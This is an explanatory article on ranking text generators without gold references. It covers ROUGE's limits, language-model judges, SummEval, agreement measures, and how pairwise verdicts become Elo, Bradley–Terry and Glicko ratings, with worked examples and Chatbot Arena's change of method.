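# Pairwise comparison and Elo ranking for evaluating generated text without gold references

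## Ranking text generators when there is no correct answer

In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two outputs written for the same input and picks the better one. The judge may be a person or a large language model. Evaluators then use many of these verdicts to rank the systems that wrote the outputs, where a system is a model or a model with a particular prompt. They usually do this with Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings, which turn wins and losses into one number per system, much as chess ratings do.

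The method is most useful where no answer key exists. The standard example is summarisation, which condenses a source document or transcript. Two careful people summarising the same news story will choose different facts and word the shared ones differently without either making a mistake.

### Word overlap with a gold reference

Even when a task has no correct answer, evaluators have traditionally treated a human-written text, called a gold reference, as the correct answer and measured how closely each output resembles it. For summaries, the usual measure is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found that 79% used ROUGE.

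ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that appear in both, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with gaps. Dividing the overlap by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that recall may not penalise an overlong summary, while precision favours a short one even if it omits relevant details. Most researchers therefore report the F1 score, which combines the two. For ROUGE-1, F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of the two texts.

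An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the source reports that a city council voted on Tuesday to close Mill Bridge from March to June so that crews can repair it. The gold reference and two candidate summaries are:

- Gold reference: "The council will close Mill Bridge for repairs until June."
- Summary A: "Councillors voted to shut the bridge from March to June while crews mend it."
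- Summary B: "The council will close Mill Bridge for good in June."

Summary A is accurate but shares only three words with the reference ("the", "bridge" and "June"). Its ROUGE-1 F1 score is 6/24, or 0.25. Summary B shares eight words and scores 16/20, or 0.80, although it is false. The gap is wider under ROUGE-2 because A shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference.

Real summaries show the same problem on a large scale. *References Matter* used three datasets with several human summaries per source and scored each human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L score was only 25 to 29 out of 100, even though competent writers had produced both the summaries and the references. The choice of reference also changed which system ranked higher. When the experimenters picked one reference per source at random, ranked the systems by ROUGE, and repeated this 100 times, the rankings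 agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Using more references makes the rankings more stable, but most datasets have only one per source. On one dataset, a common version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore, a measure that compares words by meaning, was with one.

The reference may also be a bad summary. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked experts to rate the references in CNN/DailyMail, a widely used collection of news articles. On a five-point scale, the references averaged 3.26 for coherence, against 4.18 for BART, a 2019 summariser. Many were bullet points strung together, some with advertisements for other articles left in. This is a fault of that collection more than of human writers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human references from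 five other datasets with summaries by five recent models. Their raters ranked the human text higher in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

### What the judge has to go on

The errors an evaluator can catch depend on which texts are available. With a gold reference, the evaluator can compare the output with a text that someone has already approved, though this has the drawbacks just described.

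Often the source is available but a gold reference is not. Evaluation without a gold reference is called reference-free, but the judge can still check a text against its source. For example, a judge who reads the article about Mill Bridge can see that Summary B is wrong. Researchers have automated this check in several ways. According to Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, some methods ask the same questions about the source and the summary and compare the answers, while others use a model trained to detect whether one text implies or contradicts another. *SAUCE* (2026) takes the second approach, and still describes the field as divided between reference-based and reference-free methods.

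Sometimes the judge has neither a reference nor the source, because nobody kept the source or the method withholds it. The judge can then assess only qualities of the text itself, such as grammar and flow. By those criteria, Summary B is a good sentence, and arguably crisper than Summary A.

According to *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022), a reference-free metric is in effect another text generator, so it favours outputs from models like itself and can mark down better text written by people. The paper recommends using such metrics to study how models behave, not to measure progress. Practice has gone the other way, with 66% of the uses of language-model judges surveyed in *References Matter* involving no reference. Favouritism is still a concern, and Liu and colleagues discarded every model's verdicts on its own summaries for that reason.

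### Two ways to ask for a verdict

A judge who has the source text can either score one output on a fixed scale (absolute scoring) or choose the better of two outputs for the same source (pairwise comparison). In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) tried both methods with ChatGPT, using wording close to that given to human raters. For absolute scoring, they gave it an article and a summary and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For pairwise comparison, they gave it an article and two summaries and asked only which was better, with no reasons.

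For the Mill Bridge summaries, a sensible judge might answer like this:

| Question | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring: coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute scoring: consistency with the source | 5 | 1 |
| Absolute scoring: fluency | 4 | 5 |
| Absolute scoring: relevance | 5 | 3 |
| Pairwise comparison: which is better? | chosen | |

The scores carry more information because they show where B falls short, and an editor could use them to reject any summary that scores below 4 for consistency. In *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025) describe the lack of such a threshold as the main practical limit of comparative methods, since knowing that A beats B doesn't establish whether either is fit to publish. But the scores depend on the judge having a settled idea of what separates a 4 from a 5 and applying it consistently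 over hundreds of summaries. Pairwise comparison requires no such scale, though it is prone to position bias, in which the order of the two texts in the prompt sways the judge.

Language models made both questions cheap to ask. Gao and colleagues spent about $3.20 on having ChatGPT score 1,600 summaries, and estimated that one human annotator would cost $60. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two other projects from 2023 did much to establish the practice of using models as judges. Zheng and colleagues showed that capable models could evaluate chatbots at scale, though with systematic biases, and the G-Eval method had GPT-4 fill in a form with explicit criteria. Low cost is not evidence of accuracy, so researchers still need a body of human verdicts to compare with a model's.

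### SummEval

The collection they use most for summaries is SummEval, which Fabbri and colleagues built from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Sixteen systems summarised each article, making 1,600 summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers then rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Coherence: whether the sentences build into a well-organised whole.
- Consistency: whether the source supports every statement in the summary.
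- Fluency: whether the individual sentences are grammatical and well formed.
- Relevance: whether the summary contains the important content and leaves out the rest.

A summary can score high on one criterion and low on another. One summary of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover ended a sentence with "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency, since everything in it was true, and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency and 2.8 for fluency. Expert and crowd ratings had almost no correlation across the whole collection, so most later work uses only the expert ratings.

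Even the expert ratings are less reliable than a gold standard should be. On a common index of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the three experts reached only 0.41 at first. Their agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they revisited their disagreements and could see one another's scores. The raters' scores were also not strictly absolute, because the interface showed them summaries in groups of five, with the gold reference in each group. And the systems date from 2017 to 2019, so a judge that ranks them correctly may still be unable to tell two current models apart.

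### Measuring agreement with people

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) describes two ways to calculate how well a judge agrees with a panel of people when both have scored the same summaries. Each method uses a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings match.

Summary-level agreement is the correlation between the judge's ranking of a source's summaries and the human ranking, averaged over all sources. System-level agreement averages the scores first. Each system gets one mean score over all sources from the judge and another from people, and a single correlation compares the two resulting rankings. In this invented table, each cell shows the human score and then the judge's.

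| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 2 | 4.67 / 3.67 |
| Q | 4 / 5 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 3.33 / 3.33 |
| R | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 2.00 / 2.67 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The judge gets the order wrong on every article, and summary-level agreement is about 0.17, the average of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. But its errors largely cancel out when averaged, so its averages fall in the same order as the people's and system-level agreement is a perfect 1. Someone could use this judge to decide which summariser to buy, but not to pick the best summary of a particular report.

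The bottom row uses Spearman's correlation. For n systems without ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks of a system. With three systems the denominator is 24, so ρ = 1 − Σd²/4. Only six orderings of three systems exist:

- The judge's order matches the people's: Σd² = 0 and ρ = 1.
- Two neighbours change places, which can happen in two ways: Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.5.
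- The top system drops to the bottom, or the bottom one rises to the top: Σd² = 6 and ρ = −0.5.
- The order is reversed: Σd² = 8 and ρ = −1.

A judge that ranked three systems at random would get a perfect correlation of 1 one time in six, and 0.5 or better half the time, so a high correlation over three systems is very weak evidence. A high correlation by chance is far less likely with SummEval's sixteen systems.

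Kendall's correlation, written τ, compares two orderings of the same items. Without ties, it is the number of pairs they rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairs that are easy to rank can greatly inflate it. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found a system-level τ of 0.45 for ROUGE-1 on SummEval when they counted every pair of systems. New systems typically beat old ones by about half a ROUGE point, and for pairs no further apart than that, τ was only 0.08. Few pairs on SummEval are that close, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it gives little reason to trust ROUGE for the small differences researchers most often use it to judge.

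Early results for language-model judges looked much better. Gao and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a judge and found system-level Spearman correlations with the SummEval experts of 0.83 to 0.90 across the four criteria, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 for ROUGE-1. Summary-level correlations, which they call sample-level, were only 0.42 to 0.56. But when they added definitions and step-by-step instructions to the prompt, the system-level correlation for relevance fell from 0.90 to −0.08, while the summary-level correlation barely changed.

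The choice of human raters can matter as much as the choice of judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, had 17 small, freely downloadable models score the summaries in SummEval. They pooled all 1,600 summaries, so their correlations measure neither summary-level nor system-level agreement as defined above. The correlation with all eight human raters was 0.37. Keeping only the seven largest models raised it to 0.41, and also dropping the crowd workers raised it to 0.69.

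Deutsch and colleagues suggested collecting human pairwise judgments on systems that are too close for existing metrics to separate. There are three main views on what to ask judges. Supporters of pairwise comparison hold that verdicts on which of two texts is better are more stable than scores given to each text alone, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) takes this view. Supporters of absolute scoring reply that only a score can show whether an output is good enough to use, and that a forced choice can exaggerate a difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, judges often picked a winner when their own scores showed hardly any gap. Others share the concern of Liu and colleagues that any overall verdict lets fluent prose make up for thin content. They would have the judge rate each criterion separately and check the facts against the source.

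## How verdicts become Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

With two summarisers, a hundred verdicts give one win rate, which needs no further calculation. Ten summarisers produce 45 pairwise win rates, some based on only a few verdicts, and it is rarely obvious how to rank the systems from them. Rating methods reduce these win rates to one number per system by assuming that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the gap between their numbers.

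The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out a version of this idea in 1927. He supposed that a judge's impression of an item varies from one look to the next around a fixed average, and that a judge comparing two items picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. If the averages are close, the weaker item will often win. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, give the rule in modern notation:

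P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √s)

Here μ is an item's average, s is the variance of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ is the area under the bell curve up to a given point.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found in 1929. Each item has a positive strength π, and

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

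An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 2 three times in five. If β is the natural logarithm of the strength π, the same formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j)), which depends only on the difference in log-strength. This is the logistic function, whose S-shaped curve looks much like Thurstone's. According to Ameli and colleagues, statisticians usually prefer the logistic because it allows for more upsets between competitors of very different strength, which suits real data, and because it makes the computation easier.

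### Elo's running update

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised his system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The version that evaluators of language models use has the same logistic curve, written in powers of ten. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

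where S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant K, known as the K-factor, sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose A has a rating of 1500 and B has 1400. Then E_A is 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 0.64. If A loses and K is 32, A's rating changes by 32 × (0 − 0.64), a drop of 20.5 points, which leaves A at 1479.5 and B at 1420.5. A win would have raised A's rating by 11.5 points, and a draw would have lowered it by 4.5. If A wins 64% of the time, these gains and losses cancel out on average and the gap stays near 100.

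Running the formula backwards turns a win rate p into a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)):

| Win rate of the better system | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 51% | 7 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 91% | 400 |

The scale can make small differences look large. A summariser that leads a rival by 35 points still loses 45 comparisons in every 100.

### Fitting Bradley–Terry to all the verdicts

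Elo processes verdicts one at a time. The usual way to apply the Bradley–Terry model is to take them all together and look for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If system i beat system j w_ij times, the probability of the whole set of results (the likelihood) is

L = the product, over all pairs, of p_ij^(w_ij) × p_ji^(w_ji)

where p_ij is the model's probability that i beats j. Software maximises the logarithm of L, which has the same peak and is easier to handle.

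In an invented example, summarisers A, B and C each meet each of the other two 100 times. A beats B 60–40, B beats C 60–40, and A beats C 69–31. The slope of log L with respect to a system's log-strength is its actual wins minus its expected wins under the model. At the peak every slope is zero, so each system's expected wins must equal its actual wins, which are 129 for A, 100 for B and 71 for C.

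B won exactly half of its comparisons, so it must sit midway between the other two. Call the gap on each side d. A's predicted total then has to satisfy

1 / (1 + e^−d) + 1 / (1 + e^−2d) = 1.29

and the solution is d = 0.402. To move to the chess scale, multiply a log-strength by 400 / ln 10, which is about 173.7. With B placed at 1000:

| System | Log-strength β | Rating (1000 + 400β / ln 10) |
|---|---|---|
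| A | 0.402 | 1070 |
| B | 0 | 1000 |
| C | −0.402 | 930 |

These ratings predict that A beats B 59.9% of the time, B beats C 59.9% and A beats C 69.1%. The 300 verdicts are about 90,000 times as probable under these ratings as under equal ratings for all three systems.

The fit is this good because the example was easy. A 60% win rate corresponds to odds of 1.5, and multiplying the odds for the two steps gives 2.25, or a 69.2% win rate, almost exactly A's record against C. Real results may fit less well. If A and C had split their hundred comparisons evenly, the fit would have put only 23 points between neighbours and predicted a 53% win rate for A over B, when A won 60%. The table of ratings would not have shown this mismatch. The model also cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with any set of strengths.

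The term S_A − E_A in Elo's update is the slope of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood for a single verdict, so each update moves the ratings one step in the direction that makes that verdict more likely, with K setting the step size. Many leaderboards label ratings from a full Bradley–Terry fit as "Elo", so readers have to check the method to know which they are getting.

### What the verdicts must contain

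Adding 200 points to every system's rating changes no prediction, since the model uses only differences. A rating of 1200 can therefore be interpreted only relative to other ratings in the same pool. Researchers must choose where to fix the scale, and conventions vary. Bradley and Terry made the strengths π add up to 1, while Ameli and colleagues make the log-strengths average zero. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fix one system at zero. They built the website of the same name, where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer.

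The size of a rating point can also vary. Arena, the company that now runs the site, describes its conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, with no division by ln 10, and calls this purely cosmetic. The conversion doesn't affect the ranking, but with natural logarithms a 100-point gap on that scale would mean a 56% win rate instead of 64%, so anyone turning a published gap back into a win rate needs to check the formula.

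A system that wins every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry rating. The fitted ratings must make its predicted wins equal its actual wins, so a record of 20 wins from 20 requires a predicted win rate of 100%, which no finite lead can give. The chance of 20 straight wins is 15% with a 400-point lead, 82% with 800 points and 98% with 1,200, and it keeps rising as the lead grows. The same happens to any group of systems that never loses to a system outside the group.

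The remedy is a prior, which makes extreme ratings less plausible before any verdicts come in. Arena describes one form, a penalty that grows with the size of the log-strengths and guarantees a unique solution. Another is to add imaginary results. Adding one win and one loss turns a 20–0 record into 21–1, which gives a gap of 529 points, while adding half a win and half a loss gives 645. The rating of an unbeaten system therefore depends heavily on the choice of prior, and the verdicts establish little more than that the system is well ahead. Elo ratings stay finite only because each update is finite, and an unbeaten system's rating keeps rising as long as the comparisons continue.

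The comparisons must also link all the systems, directly or through others. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, the ratings of C and D could both shift by the same amount without changing the likelihood. Comparing B with C would link the two pairs, so the ratings of A and D could be compared even though no judge had compared them directly. With only a few B–C verdicts, however, the gap between A and D would be very uncertain.

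### Ties and graded verdicts

The original Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, but judges comparing summaries often want to declare one. Most evaluators count a tie as half a win for each side. A system with 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses then scores 70%, which corresponds to a lead of 147 Elo points. Discarding the ties would raise its win rate to 75% and its lead to 191 points.

Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items falls below a threshold:

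P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + νπ_j)

Swapping i and j in the formula gives the chance that j wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The constant ν is at least 1, and ties are impossible when it equals 1. When ν is 2, evenly matched systems tie a third of the time, and a system rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins 47% of comparisons, loses 22% and ties 31%. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chances of a win, a loss and a tie proportional to π_i, π_j and ν√(π_iπ_j).

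Both models make ties more likely the closer two systems are in strength. Ameli and colleagues found that with a single value of ν for all pairs, the models' errors on ties in Chatbot Arena exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie differ from pair to pair reduced the errors about a hundredfold.

A tie may be only weak evidence that two models are close in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, replayed three sets of Chatbot Arena votes in the order visitors cast them, predicting each result before updating the ratings. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each set. When the ratings ignored draws, predictions improved on average by 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for an update-by-update version of Bradley–Terry, even though draws still counted among the results to predict. Skipping the same number of updates at random had no such effect.

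The likely reason is that some questions produce ties whichever models answer them. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while how close the two models' ratings were hardly mattered. In summarization, a short news item with one obvious main point might also produce ties. The gains are small, with Elo's accuracy rising from 43.9% to 45.0% on one of the three sets. Tang and colleagues tested only ratings that change after every vote, so their result applies less directly to a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a finished collection of votes.

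Counting a tie as half a win means fitting the ratings to a target of 0.5, where a win has a target of 1. The target can also be any other fraction between 0 and 1, so it can reflect how strongly a judge prefers one output. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which a language model scores two answers from 0 to 10 each. The software converts the scores, s_A and s_B, into a target probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.3(s_A − s_B)). Scores of 10 and 9 give a target of 0.57, and scores of 10 and 1 give 0.94.

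Lushtaku and colleagues tested this on 20 models, using 2,000 comparisons that people had also judged. Graded targets brought the ratings significantly closer to those from human votes than plain wins and losses did. The ratings were still off by an average of 54 points per model. A 54-point gap corresponds to a 58% win rate, so these ratings could easily misorder two similar systems.

Graded targets also change what a rating measures. Suppose a judge scores system A one point above system B on every source. Under plain verdicts, A wins every comparison and its lead is infinite, but graded targets give it a lead of 52 Elo points. That lead reflects the gap between the judge's scores, and it depends on the constant 0.3 that the designers chose.

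### Intervals around a rating

A rating calculated from a sample of verdicts needs a margin of error, and the simplest way to get one is the bootstrap. From 300 verdicts, a program draws 300 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the model to this new set, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of each system's ratings. If judges gave several verdicts on summaries of the same article, the program should instead draw articles, each with all its verdicts, because verdicts on the same article are not independent.

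Lopsided records also cause problems in the redrawn sets. A system with 19 wins and 1 loss will have no losses in more than a third of them, and without a prior, its rating in each of those will be infinite.

Formulas can also give confidence intervals, without any redrawing. For the three invented summarisers, the 60–40 result between A and B gives a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 144 points for the gap between them. Including the comparisons with C narrows the interval to 13 to 127, because A's and B's results against C also provide information about the gap. The narrower interval is reliable only if one number per system can explain all three results.

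Chiang and colleagues compared both methods in a simulation and chose the "sandwich" formula, named for the shape of its matrix product, because it gave narrower intervals on large samples. The formula remains valid when win rates don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, although the ratings are then only the best available approximation.

Rating intervals can be converted into rank intervals. Arena gives each model a best possible rank of one more than the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. If three systems have intervals of 1040–1100, 1020–1060 and 950–990, the first two could each rank first or second, and the last ranks third.

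These intervals don't account for a bias that all the verdicts share. If a judge consistently prefers longer summaries, more verdicts will narrow the interval around the wrong rating.

### Why the order of comparisons changes an Elo rating

Suppose systems A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1500, K is 32, and they are compared ten times. A wins the first five comparisons and loses the last five. A ends at 1475 and B at 1525, so B appears to be better, with an expected win rate of 57%. If A instead loses the first five and wins the last five, the ratings are reversed. Bradley–Terry rates the two systems equal in both cases because its likelihood depends only on how many times each system beat the other.

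Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. But a summariser with fixed weights and a fixed prompt doesn't change between articles, and the order of its verdicts usually depends only on how someone arranged the files.

A smaller K reduces the problem. With K at 4, the same five wins and five losses leave A and B one point apart, but ratings take much longer to move away from their starting values. However many times two evenly matched systems meet, the gap between their ratings keeps fluctuating. At K = 32, its standard deviation is roughly 75 points, more than the 70-point gap that corresponds to a true win rate of 60%. At K = 1, it is about 13 points.

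In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues measured these effects when Elo was the usual choice for rating language models. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, in which the better model had a fixed probability of winning, between 0.51 and 0.6. They calculated Elo ratings with K set at 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64, either from one ordering of the results or as an average over 100 random reorderings of the same results.

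At a win probability of 0.6, the ratings were stable. Close to 0.5, ratings computed from a single ordering of the comparisons kept crossing, and the weaker model sometimes finished with the higher rating, more often when K was high. Averaging over 100 orderings largely fixed this. With human verdicts on a few small models of the time, ratings were likewise steady for a pair that split 64–36 and erratic for a pair that split 51–49.

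Reordering the comparisons removes the effect of their order but not the chance variation in the verdicts. When the better system's true win probability is 0.51, the weaker system will win at least half of 1,000 comparisons in roughly one experiment out of four, and reordering cannot then put the better system ahead.

In the same paper, Boubdir and colleagues tested "transitivity" by simulating comparisons of A with B and of B with C, then checking whether Elo ranked the models A, B, C. In one case, A beat B with probability 0.75 and B beat C with probability 0.51. With K = 1 and 100 orderings, Elo wrongly put C (1361) above B (1343). With K = 16, it got the order right. They suggest that K = 1 makes the updates too small, and the arithmetic supports them, because B's losses to A lower its rating directly, while C's rating falls only later, through its comparisons with B.

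This simulation shows that Elo can fail to recover a built-in order. It used no judge and included no comparisons between A and C, so it doesn't test whether a person or a language model would prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A.

### Elo, Bradley–Terry and Glicko on the same verdicts

Two years later, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, ran several rating methods on the same human verdicts. Besides Elo and Bradley–Terry they included Glicko, which the statistician Mark Glickman introduced in 1995. Glicko keeps a second number for each system, the rating deviation σ, which starts high and shrinks as results come in. A system with a high deviation moves further after each result. Glicko also discounts the rating gap when the opponent's rating is uncertain, multiplying it by

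g(σ) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²σ²/π²), with q = ln 10 / 400

where π is the ordinary 3.14159. A 100-point lead over an opponent with a deviation of 350 gives an expected score of 60%, where Elo would give 64%.

The verdicts came from two datasets. The first had 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 comparisons per model. The second, from a tool called SLAM for comparing models on a particular business's tasks, had only 2,858 verdicts on 11 models, but these were spread almost evenly, with 501 to 529 comparisons per model.

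Daynauth and colleagues took sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, and counted how often the final ranking kept that order. They also fitted each method to three quarters of the verdicts and used F1 to score its predictions of the rest. F1 here measures how closely predicted win counts match actual ones, so predicting 50 wins for a system that won 60 scores 0.91.

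| | Elo | Bradley–Terry | Glicko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: order of three kept | 68.2% | 77.3% | 56.5% |
| SLAM: order of three kept | 52.5% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Chatbot Arena: F1 on new verdicts | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| SLAM: F1 on new verdicts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

On SLAM, the choice of method hardly mattered. Spearman correlations between the three rankings ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, and ranking by win rate alone agreed with them nearly as well. On Chatbot Arena the correlations were lower, with a minimum of 0.81 between Bradley–Terry and Glicko. Most tests of summarisers resemble SLAM, with a fixed set of systems that all summarise the same articles. If every system is also compared with every other equally often, the evaluator can worry less about which method to use.

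Daynauth and colleagues recommend against Elo because its results changed so much with K, even though it predicted new Chatbot Arena votes best. They also found Elo's rankings unstable after more than 1,000 reorderings, whereas Boubdir and colleagues had thought 100 were enough. Both findings could be right, because averaging 1,000 orderings reduces a 75-point variation to 2–3 points, which is negligible for most pairs but can still swap two systems with nearly equal ratings.

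The paper recommends Glicko for large, uneven collections and Bradley–Terry for small or balanced ones. Its summary credits Glicko with preserving transitivity well, but on Chatbot Arena, Glicko kept the order of three models less often than Elo or Bradley–Terry.

Their explanation for Bradley–Terry's weaker predictions is also hard to accept as it stands. They suggest that it overestimates dominant models such as GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, each system's predicted wins add up to its actual total. The predicted wins can be divided wrongly among opponents, and a different treatment of ties could distort the predictions, but a system's total can't be too high on the verdicts used for the fit.

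### Why Chatbot Arena changed its method

Chatbot Arena launched in May 2023 with Elo ratings and replaced them that December, when it had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained the decision in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The designers had wanted a K small enough to keep ratings stable but large enough for new models to rise quickly, and no single value did both. Their workaround was to shuffle the votes 1,000 times and combine the resulting ratings.

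This made the ratings steady but left the intervals too wide. The team had taken the intervals from the same 1,000 shuffles, so they reflected how much a single Elo run varies with vote order. Bootstrapping a Bradley–Terry fit instead measured the uncertainty due to the limited number of votes, and new models with few votes correctly got wider intervals.

LMSYS also pointed out that it had every vote in one place, so it didn't need a rule that players anywhere could apply after each game, as chess federations do. Most of the models were also static, so there was little need to track changes in skill. The average ratings and the order of models hardly changed under the new method, so the benefit was mainly more stable ratings and accurate confidence intervals.

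The assumption that models are static can still fail, because companies can alter a model without changing its name. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap equivalent to a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS could not tell at first whether visitors really preferred the March version, because the site's visitors might have changed over the summer and that version had not been compared with the models that arrived after July. The team put it back on the site to collect new votes.

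Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, so that pairs it shows often don't dominate the fit. LMArena's current leaderboards use *Arena-Rank*, which still fits a Bradley–Terry model but adds a reweighting step for models with fewer comparisons and calculates confidence intervals by formula instead of by bootstrap.

Elo still appears in research on language-model judges. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four models judge about 13,000 pairs of outputs from 16 systems. They describe the Elo update, but because its results depend on the order of the comparisons, they also fit a Bradley–Terry model, counting each tie as half a win.

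## The case for comparing outputs in pairs

Suppose two editors share the work of scoring summaries from 1 to 5. A strict editor gives Summary A a 3, and a lenient one gives Summary B a 4. B has the higher score, yet both editors might have picked A if they had read the two side by side. Pairwise comparison is meant to avoid this problem. An editor who compares two texts applies the same standard to both, so it doesn't matter how strict the editor is.

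The argument is weaker when one language model scores every output, because a uniformly strict model lowers every system's average by the same amount. But a model's standard can vary between calls, and *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that the rating scale itself affects model judges. Supporters also claim that pairwise comparison detects differences too small to change a score, and that it can still separate systems when a judge gives nearly all of them top marks.

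### Evidence from human judges

The best direct test of the argument on people is *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), which reports seven experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The 100 participants in each experiment were randomly given one of two versions of a task. In the scoring version, they estimated a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the comparison version, they saw the items in pairs and chose the one they thought had the higher number.

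Shah and colleagues converted the numbers into comparisons so they could measure both versions the same way, and they counted a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers. For advertising taglines and image search results, which had none, the error rate is how often participants disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
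|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparison produced fewer errors on every task. It was also faster, probably in part because each answer covered two items. The advantage was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a piece of writing.

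Anyone can sort scores into an order, but Shah and colleagues conclude that scores don't necessarily contain as much information as comparisons, because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. Having to produce a number adds errors of its own.

A comparison still gives only one of two answers, where a score can give a hundred. Whether its lower error rate makes up for this depends on the size of the difference. Let σ_c be the typical size of the random error in a score and σ_o the equivalent for a comparison. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, the smallest worst-case squared error per item is

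- dσ_c²/n for scores
- c × dσ_o²/n for comparisons, where c depends on how far apart the items are relative to σ_o.

Both expressions depend on n and d in the same way, so comparison is better whenever its random error is low enough, regardless of the number of items or judgments. The proof doesn't establish how low the error must be, because its upper and lower limits for c differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring each method's noise in a pilot on items with known answers.

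They also estimated the value of every item in three of the experiments, using answers from five people at a time. Comparisons recovered the order better than scores in all three. For distances between cities, Kendall's correlation with the true order was 0.55 from comparisons and 0.09 from scores. Comparisons also gave better estimates of the values for distances and piano notes, but slightly worse ones for spelling mistakes. The case for comparison is therefore stronger when an evaluator needs only a ranking than when they need to know how good each output is.

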